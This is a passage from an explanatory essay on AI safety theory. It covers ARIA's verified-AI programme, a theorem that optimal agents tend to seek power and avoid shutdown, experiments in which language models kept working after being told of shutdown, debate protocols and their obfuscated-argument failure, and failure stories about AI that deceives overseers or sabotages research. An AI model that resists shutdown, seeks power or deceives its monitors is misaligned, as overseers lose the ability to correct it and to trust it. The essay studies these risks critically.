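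Ammann also proposes comparing the world model with incoming observations and switching to a trusted backup system if they disagree. The workshop critic objected that this would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee depends on the model, and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong, though this helps only if the discrepancy appears before the harm does.

The specification raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues say one reason to fear advanced AI is that what people specify can differ from what they intend, and their own safety specifications could have the same flaw. They suggest using several specifications at once, and want society to decide collectively which risks are acceptable. Another approach is to specify something much simpler than safety. In a comment on Ammann's post, their co-author Steve Omohundro gives the example of a machine that makes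 DNA. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and engineers would have to prove only that the machine can't make anything else. That proof could be correct even if the board had permitted a dangerous sequence by mistake.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has backed these ideas with £59 million through a programme that Dalrymple originally directed. According to *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan for the programme from May 2026, the original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement to use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks a proof of safety before the AI's output takes effect.

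The plan changed because AI improved faster than the plan's designers had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its £18 million machine-learning project because he had come to expect that AI companies would soon develop most of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went into software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

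ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, states that rapid progress had also disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The programme therefore had to abandon forecasts about companies and governments that no theorem could have guaranteed. The main objection from the programme's critics, about world models and specifications, remains largely untested.

The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, and has committed £22 million to eight projects that use AI to help prove that software and hardware are secure. In its call for proposals, ARIA gives a reason much like the one Athalye and colleagues gave about image classifiers. An attacker needs only one way in, so defenders have to secure every entry point. Proving software and hardware secure is a narrower goal than proving an AI system safe, but it is better understood. In an earlier American military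 programme, verified components withstood sustained red teaming, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Ammann notes that proving has historically become much harder as systems grow, and hopes that AI can change that.

If AI systems write the proofs and a small trusted program checks them, people don't have to trust the AI's reasoning. They still have to trust the specifications and assumptions, which Ammann says humans will need to examine most carefully. ARIA is also paying for tests of these specifications and assumptions. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a funding round, opened in September 2026, that offers teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build verified software, which a separate red team will then attack. If the proofs are correct, any successful attack must exploit something that the specification or its assumptions left out. The programme is due to end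 in late 2027.

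## A theorem that most goals favour gaining power

Projects like ARIA's try to prove that a system is safe. One of the best-known theorems in alignment theory instead supports the worry that a highly capable AI system would try to gain power, or at least stop people from switching it off, whatever its goal was.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with a wide range of goals, so he expected many intelligent agents to pursue them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. Sceptics replied that people who fear this are projecting human drives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make the argument precise enough to prove. A leading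 machine-learning conference published the paper in 2021.

### States, rewards and optimal policies

Turner and colleagues use a standard model called a Markov decision process. The world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state.

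The agent values a reward t steps away at γᵗ times its size, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy that leads through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is therefore worth R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, and an optimal policy maximises this total. Most work on such models starts from a known reward function, but Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

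Suppose an agent has two actions. "Stop" leads to an end state, which the agent can never leave and which might represent shutdown. "Continue" leads to a junction where it can choose among three other end states. Suppose also that the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and that the agent cares only about the long run. It should then go to the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be that state, and ties have probability zero, so "continue" is optimal with probability 3/4. With 99 end states beyond the junction, the probability would be 99%.

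This agent has no survival instinct. It usually avoids A because A is one place and there are three others.

The result does depend on how patient the agent is. An agent that discounts the future also counts the reward at the junction itself, so it compares A's reward with (1 − γ)h + γm, where h is the junction's reward and m is the best of the other three. If all the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, h averages 1/2 and m averages 3/4, so "continue" is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/4. That is 72.5% for γ = 0.9, but only 50% for an agent that looks one step ahead.

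### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Formally, the power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the value of the best policy from s for a given reward function, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

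With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, an agent in A collects A's reward forever, so A's power is the average reward, 1/2. An agent at the junction can pick the best of three rewards, so the junction's power is 3/4. This matches the probability above because the chance that A's reward falls below the best of the other three equals the average value of that best reward. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

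It is not true by definition that optimal policies seek power. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The route to the more powerful state is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most goals. A theorem therefore needs conditions on the environment.

### The symmetry argument

The proof does not need the strong assumption that rewards are independent and drawn from a single distribution. Suppose the rewards of A, B, C and D are 10, 3, 2 and 1, so that "stop" is optimal. Swapping the rewards of A and B makes "continue" optimal, and the same swap works for any rewards that make "stop" strictly better. Each arrangement that favours "stop" therefore has its own partner that favours "continue", so arrangements favouring "stop" can never outnumber those favouring "continue". The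 four numbers in this example can be arranged in 24 ways. Six of these put the 10 on A and favour "stop", and the other 18 favour "continue".

Turner and colleagues compare the general proof to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function. They require the options that follow one action to contain a copy of the options that follow the other, which means that swapping some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Then, whichever reward function one starts from, at least as many rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other. The theorem guarantees no larger margin in general, and the three-to-one majority in the example comes from having three possible swaps.

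Few realistic environments contain exact copies of this kind. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a broader result for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, for which only where they end up matters. For most reward functions, such an agent will not settle permanently in a given state if it could settle in several others. A robot might still pause in the middle of a room, because it can leave again. But it can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid being shut down. In Pac-Man, a player who dies reaches a single "game over" state, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

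### Is the proof valid?

A theorem about AI can mislead people if its proof is wrong, its definitions don't capture what they care about, or real systems don't satisfy its premises. The proof is the least controversial part here, though Turner did have to correct an early version of the theory. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he softened his claims and explained that one relationship he had shown was "a bit tautological" because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. The philosophers who have since criticised the theorem accept the published proof but object to what people infer from it.

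### Does the definition capture what people fear?

The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that an agent with power in this sense is just well placed to achieve its goals, so even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it. The argument for catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

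Turner and colleagues conjecture the stronger version, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but don't claim to have proved it. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else. They also admit that their definition of power can give odd results for agents with limited knowledge. For example, one possible policy has you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win. Their alternative definition uses the best policy the agent knows about.

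Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* studies agents with randomly chosen desires. It finds that rationality biases them towards some kinds of choice, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve their current desires, which supports part of Bostrom's thesis. But Thorstad reports that Gallow doubts that a preference for keeping options open would lead an agent to disempower people, since that could reduce its options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

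Another difficulty is that choices often can't be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose an agent can have either a laboratory or a newspaper. Neither choice contains a copy of the other's options, so which gives more power depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that power is instrumentally convergent but argues that many real choices are like this, and that convergence then predicts nothing. He expects it to predict more when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, the theory is less informative about the everyday choices researchers can observe than about these extreme cases.

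Thorstad's most original objection concerns how the theorem counts options. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states in the example above and the world beyond the junction still has three, the best reward lies in Dreamland with probability 9/12, so the same reasoning implies that most agents would choose Dreamland.

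If that were true, the danger would be easy to fix. If it is false, this is presumably because a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are much alike and value them similarly. In that case, counting states was a poor guide to the agent's choice. A defender could answer that states of the outside world differ in ways that matter to many goals, while sheep-counting states don't. This seems right, but it assumes something about which goals agents are likely to have, and the symmetry argument was attractive because it seemed to need very few such assumptions.

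### Do trained systems satisfy the premises?

Turner and colleagues warn that their theorem covers optimal policies in fully observable worlds, whereas real agents see only part of their surroundings and rarely act optimally. The theorem also counts each rearrangement of a reward function equally, although developers try to choose good ones. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This is an example of the gap between what developers specify and what they intend.

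Thorstad thinks the equal weighting is the deeper problem. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but he could not easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more possible sets of values that favour crime, but doesn't make him much more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, the number of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown doesn't determine how likely training is to produce one.

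Turner now criticises how people use his results. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (Turner, 2026), he objects to the claim that danger is a fact about reality or about the set of possible plans. He argues that reality determines which plans exist and how much less likely a safe plan is to succeed, but whether an AI accepts a lower chance of success depends on its "psychology", by which he means anything that affects how it computes its next action. Given the same possible plans, one system can choose whichever is most likely to work while another refuses anything dangerous.

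He also now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, because a trained agent does not necessarily pursue the reward that shaped it. The abstract of the 2021 conference version refers to agents pursuing "the objectives we specify for them", which the current version changes to "their objectives".

One reader of Turner's article defended counting possibilities as a reasonable first guess. Gas spreads through two connected containers because nearly all arrangements of its particles are spread out. This explanation holds even though a clever device could in principle sort the particles. The reader did not claim to know whether AI training resembles the gas or the sorting device. The answer depends on how strongly training favours some goals over others, which we can't learn by counting goals.

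### Weaker premises

Two later papers try to bring the theorem closer to real systems. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, no longer require the agent to be optimal or to observe everything. Their result depends on whether someone can retarget the agent, meaning change its choice by changing a setting such as its goal. One of their examples is a decision rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule doesn't maximise anything, but five of its six settings lead to B. If B stands for a larger set of outcomes, such as everything an agent can do while it is still running, most settings keep the agent running.

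A procedure that chooses A under every setting is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli call such a procedure "stubborn", and their theorem doesn't apply to it. The extension covers many more kinds of agent, but developers could try to build a system outside its scope, one that accepts shutdown whatever other goal it has.

Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the objection that training rules out most reward functions. Their agent has learned a reward function that fits its training, and then meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or move on to states it never saw in training. For any learned function that favours shutdown, they construct a second function by swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a new state to which the agent can keep returning. The swap changes none of the rewards in training,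 so both functions fit the training equally well. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, the second function makes it avoid shutdown.

Moving from there to a probability requires the further assumption, identified in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad considers this implausible for current models, which learn general features of situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one.

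He is right about equal probabilities, but the conclusion might hold without them. Suppose each function favouring shutdown has n swapped versions, and training is w times as likely to produce each of these as the original. If these functions are the only candidates, the chance that the agent favours shutdown is 1/(1 + nw).

| Swapped versions (n) | Relative likelihood of each (w) | Chance that the agent favours shutdown |
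|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9% |

Good generalisation makes w small, and a world with many possibilities makes n large. The theorem doesn't give a value for either, and only evidence about training can determine w. Dreamland shows that n depends on how someone divides the world into states.

### What the shutdown experiments measure

Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) that at first looks like a direct test. They gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

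These results depended heavily on the instructions. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when they explained in the prompt that the way to comply was to keep requesting problems. It also disappeared when they gave the models a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

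This pattern suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish their assigned task under conflicting instructions. That is still a safety problem, since a user might word an instruction badly. But it is weak evidence about the theorem, which concerns what share of possible goals would make an optimal agent avoid shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues observed a few models on one task, and those models may not be optimising any fixed goal. Even if every model had resisted, or every model had complied, the result would not have confirmed or refuted the theorem. Universal compliance, for example, could mean that training had produced some of the goals that favour shutdown.

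*SysAdmin* (2026), a broader test, reports how often models sought power while doing system administration. A language model acting as judge found power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks, and correcting for the judge's errors lowered that rate. The judge readily detected the behaviour when the researchers explicitly directed models to seek power, so missed cases alone don't explain the low rate. These models rarely sought power in these tasks, but they may have had little to gain from it.

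*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) comes closer to addressing how training affects goals. It compares versions of the OLMo-3 model saved at different stages of training, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A judge model scores their responses to prompts about classic convergent aims. This comparison can show whether more training makes these responses more common, but not how many other goals would have fitted the same training or how likely the model was to learn each one.

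The theorem's premises fit simple agents in small artificial worlds much better. Thorstad discusses work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button delays shutdown. Agents with ordinary training often learn to press the button if this lets them collect more coins, as expected of nearly optimal policies. Cullen and colleagues changed the training reward so that agents learned to be neutral about how long they ran, while still collecting nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Developers can therefore train away the incentive to delay shutdown, at least on a grid. Thorstad objects that a neutral agent will often give up a longer run in which it could have done more good. But even this experiment rewarded only one kind of goal, not a sample of the range that the theorem covers.

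To test the premises directly, researchers could train many agents that differ only in their goals, then give each one an unfamiliar chance to shut down. They could estimate w from how often the agents took it. They could also add more alternatives to shutdown and check whether the agents avoided shutdown more often, as the counting argument implies. None of the experiments above does this. It should be feasible in small worlds, but Thorstad's objection about generalisation would then apply to the results, because simple agents don't generalise as language models do.

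### The strongest claim the theorem supports

In any finite decision problem with the required symmetry, at least as many rearrangements of a reward function favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative. If shutdown is a single permanent state and the agent could instead settle in any of several others, avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal in the long run for most reward functions.

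This refutes the view that a machine would resist shutdown only if someone gave it a human-like will to live. Developers who build a strong optimiser therefore can't assume it will accept shutdown just because they never gave it a reason to refuse. They need evidence that its training favours goals compatible with shutdown, or that it accepts shutdown whatever its goal. Turner and colleagues write, however, that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

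## Debate between AI systems: a theorem, experiments and a repaired theorem

Developers train language models partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. This stops working once the answers are too hard for people to judge. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and debate is one of the main proposals for solving it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge.

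Both systems see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one system, Alice, says Alaska while the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she concedes. The judge only has to assess the last disputed point, rather than compare everything about Alaska with everything about Bali.

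The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. They also proved a theorem about how much a weak judge could learn from two perfect debaters.

### One path through a tree

A question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a checker can verify in polynomial time. A single AI system with no opponent can help a judge answer questions in NP, because the system finds the proof and the judge checks it.

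Many questions have no known proof of this kind. A simple illustration is whether Alice can force a win in a tiny game where she moves first and Bob replies.

| Alice's move | Bob replies left | Bob replies right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Right | Alice wins | Alice wins |

To prove that she can win, Alice has to show that she wins whatever Bob does, which here means showing both outcomes in the bottom row. Showing that she wins if both players go left isn't enough, because Bob could go right. In a game of 40 moves with two options each, Bob makes 20 choices, so Alice would have to show 2²⁰ lines of play, or about a million.

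In a debate, Alice and Bob play the game, and the judge checks the rules and sees who won. If Alice can force a win, she will win by playing perfectly, and if she can't, Bob will. The judge follows only one line of 40 moves, but it is good evidence about all the other lines because either player would have switched to a better one.

An unchallenged argument can settle whether there is some x that the judge H would accept as proof for the question q (∃x H(q, x)). Debate can settle whether there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further answer, and so on, ending in a transcript that the judge accepts (∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)). If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, which are those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE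 contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this.

The same method works for questions that aren't games. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. At least one of her figures must be wrong, so Bob points to that half and she divides it again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

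Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem assumes perfect play, which can require unlimited computing power.

### The six-pixel experiment

The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of each picture, all from the digit itself. When the pixels were chosen at random, it classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time.

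In the debate, two players saw the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge then chose between the two digits. The honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures. With four pixels in total, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. Choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, so Irving and colleagues tried all nine possible lies for each picture and counted a loss for the honest player if any of them worked.

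About half of the improvement depended on making the liar name its digit in advance. When the liar could win by leading the judge to any wrong digit, the honest player's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

The players were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment didn't test whether training would produce honest debaters. The players could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. Most importantly, they had an advantage over the judge because they could see more, whereas safety researchers worry about AI systems that would also reason better than the judge. Irving and colleagues substituted extra information for extra ability, as most later experiments have done.

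### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems. They selected judges who passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could follow an argument but wouldn't already know the answer.

The trials exposed several weaknesses in the rules. Dishonest debaters could be evasive, or use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano dealt with ambiguity by allowing cross-examination. With AI debaters, this means saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. For human debaters, they proposed using a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of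 the debate.

They found no remedy for another tactic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks some other claim A that, as far as anyone can tell, is 50% likely to be true, and argues for two steps:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these steps is false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then splits each step the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 small steps and one is false, so a judge who checks a step at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater may have excellent independent reasons to believe F is false, but can't point to the mistake.

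They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long that nobody has factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater could still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one was false could factor the number.

A judge might learn to distrust that argument. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, and Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every problem they were studying. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist, just as an honest one can, that there must be a mistake somewhere.

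These trials did not refute the 2018 theorem, since a debater with unlimited computing power would find the false step, but they showed how much the theorem depends on assuming such a debater. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use random choices and occasionally be wrong. Debate then loses nearly all of its theoretical advantage over a single unchallenged argument. Irving and others had raised the general problem some years earlier, and the trials showed that people could often build arguments with hard-to-find false steps in ordinary language.

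### Two repairs

The first repair, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), removes the hidden steps by requiring the debaters to be able to write out the complete argument. If one step is wrong, the opponent can point to it and a person can check it. The honest side needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements is fixed, so a person would check no more sentences of a 300-page contract than of a 3-page one. The researchers also wrote a version of one main theorem in the proof language Lean, so that a computer can check it.

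This repair assumes that the AI can produce a complete argument that careful people could check step by step. For a large program, the AI might have to document in advance how every piece of code works. The 2018 version was attractive partly because the debaters could skip everything they agreed on.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brings that shortcut back with different rules. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true and doesn't have to find a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. She gains if Bob's next estimates show that she was right, and she gains more if his error was larger. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's next estimates.

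Suppose Alice makes twelve subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 1/12 chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which his estimate is off by only 1/12. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error there is at most 1/144. She can't gain from hiding the flaw because she can't find it either. In general, the theorem shows that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power than she does and whose estimates she can't, on average, tell from the truth.

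Bob could misuse this freedom by casting a little doubt on every step of a true argument. The theorem therefore adds an assumption called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Two arguments with twelve parts each can have different values of ρ. The first is a chain in which every step must hold. If one step chosen at random is wrong, the conclusion certainly fails, but each step has only a 1/12 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 12. The second argument concludes that most of twelve studies support a drug, because eight of them do. At least two of those eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If two of the eight, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

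The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows like ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, three rounds need 12³ = 1,728 debates for the chain and 4³ = 64 for the studies. The reduction is largest for arguments that combine many pieces of evidence. But the theorem's limit on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, and for twelve subclaims this factor is about 69 billion. Bob may need far less computation in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

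If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses on average even when her conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an error on the safe side, since the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because they depend on every step, and the paper suggests checking them by computer instead.

The repaired theorem also had to be corrected. The paper first appeared in June 2025, and an early version defined stability incorrectly in its main theorem. The definition limited changes in conditional probabilities, which describe how likely a subclaim is given other information, when it should have limited changes in each subclaim's overall probability. Three computer scientists, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the mistake, and a corrected version with their names on it appeared in July 2026. Trials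 with people had exposed an unrealistic premise in the first debate theorem, but finding this error took specialists reading the proof.

The corrected theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the proof uses the true answers to construct him, so nobody could run the procedure. The theorem also guarantees only that honesty is the better strategy on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) claims a worst-case guarantee for the same class of stable problems, with simpler rules. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that need only one AI system and no opponent. None of this work establishes that training will produce good debaters, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should make learning central to the subject.

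### Whether judges do better

Experiments test the more practical question of whether a debate helps a judge reach the right answer. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Consultancy is close to how people use a chatbot. In most experiments, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three such studies, one by Michael and colleagues in 2023 and two by teams led by Khan and by Kenton in 2024. The judges, who included both humans and language models, were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. In the human consultancies, many mistakes came from consultants obscuring relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate has a reason to bring up.

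Beating a consultant who lies half the time is a low standard, however. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments and finds that debate improved accuracy when the debaters could see information that the judge could not, but not when the judge had the same information, or nearly the same. Two studies by Parrish and colleagues in 2022 found no benefit for people answering hard reading questions, and Kenton and colleagues had similar trouble in 2024. These null results matter because a judge facing a superhuman system might have all the information and still not understand it.

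The results from 2026 are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps with the task Irving and colleagues intended it for, rewarding a model more capable than its judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds a benefit only for human judges. It measures judges' beliefs both before and after the debate, which is a better method because a judge who already knew the answer would otherwise count as a success for debate. If 80% of judges are right beforehand and 84% afterwards, debate has added at most four percentage points. Judges who began with low confidence gained more, and judges who ended with high confidence were more often right.

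The difference between people and weaker models is a problem for the original plan. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected that AI models trained to imitate human judges would decide most debates. A model trained this way might judge better than the weaker models in the experiment, but someone would have to test that.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, describe how a developer might combine such theorems and experiments in a safety case. They call their work the first detailed safety case sketch based mainly on theory about training instead of evaluation results. The sketch covers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The system works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time and sends back a paper, and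 then the developers reset the data centre.

The argument has four main claims: training has taught the system to debate well, good debating means its answers are mostly correct, its error rate stays low during use, and the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. The table breaks these claims into premises.

| Premise | Proposed evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Models exist that can debate well with realistic computing power | A theorem about the debate rules | Proof |
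| Further training would bring little improvement | Diminishing returns, and outputs that look reasonable | Measurement |
| The model has not avoided strategies that training would have rewarded | No reliable method yet | Missing |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as hearing every possible argument | A theorem that rules out obfuscated arguments | Proof |
| Small errors do not change those answers | None yet | Missing |
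| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates, checked against known answers where possible | Measurement |
| AI models that stand in for human judges don't deliberately misrepresent them | Tests showing that they lack the ability to scheme | Measurement |
| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training, with checks that it is set up correctly | Mostly measurement |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | Limits on what the system can reach and do | Argument about the setting |

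Nobody can hear every possible argument about a research paper, so nobody can test whether a debate gives the answer people would reach if they did. The two proofs would replace that test, but they don't establish that hearing every argument would lead people to the truth. That depends on the human judges, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. In mathematics, researchers can compare judges' decisions with known answers, but judges who do well there may do badly on questions whose answers nobody can check.

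Repeating the debate helps only with some errors. The sketch proposes accepting a finished paper only if it survives several separate debates. If a false paper had a 20% chance of surviving each debate, it would survive five independent debates about 0.03% of the time. But five debates may be little better than one if the paper survives by exploiting a bias that all the judges share.

The missing evidence on exploration may be more serious. A model that doesn't want people to learn of a good counterargument could avoid ever using it in training, so that training never reinforces it. When the model stopped improving, researchers might wrongly conclude that it was playing perfectly. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this but say none yet gives a robust guarantee. The proofs were also less secure than they seemed. The sketch appeared in May 2025 and relied on the forthcoming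 prover-estimator theorem, but an early version of that theorem turned out to contain the mistake about stability. Buhl and colleagues say nobody can yet make a strong case from their sketch.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can lead the judge to the right answer while framing true evidence to influence the judge in some other way. A theorem about the verdict doesn't rule this out.

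### What the debate is about

When OpenAI recruited Aaronson in 2022, its alignment team was more excited about debate than about any other theoretical direction. But his difficulty applies to debate too, because nobody has a mathematical statement of "this AI will be nice" for a judge to check.

The two repairs partly answer him by treating human judgement as a black box. The debaters may ask what a person would say about a small question, without anyone having to write down the rule the person is using. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main classical theorems become false once a computation can consult such a box. They recover efficient checking by making two systems compete.

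The black box removes the need to define "correct" for the small questions at the end of a debate. Someone still has to supply a way of breaking the large question into small ones, which the prover-estimator theorem assumes is available. A dispute about a program can end with the question of which version of a software library is installed, which a person can look up. Buhl and colleagues consider only research questions that don't require value judgements. Nobody has a list of small, checkable questions whose answers would together establish that an AI will be nice.

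## Estimating rare failures by analysis instead of sampling

The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, wants to use a neural network's weights to estimate how often the network will fail, without having to observe a failure in testing. In 2025, its researchers set the goal of making these estimates at least as accurate as those from random testing with the same amount of computing power.

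### Plausible stories of failure

Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate and now leads the Center, described how he works in *My research methodology* (2021). He proposes a method of training AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the method produces a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds such a story, he revises or replaces the method and tries again. He wants a method that works in the worst case, so even an unlikely story is enough reason to change the method, as long as it is possible.

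One of Christiano's stories is about an AI that searches for plans whose predicted results look good to people on video. If the AI understands the world better than they do, it might find a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows them fake footage they like. He didn't know whether this would ever happen, but the story was consistent with everything he knew, and that was enough reason for him to look for a better method.

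He argues that this process can be much faster than experiment, because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could describe a plausible failure. He did not expect a proof that such a method was safe. At best there would be convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a flaw, and experiments might still reveal one. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter.

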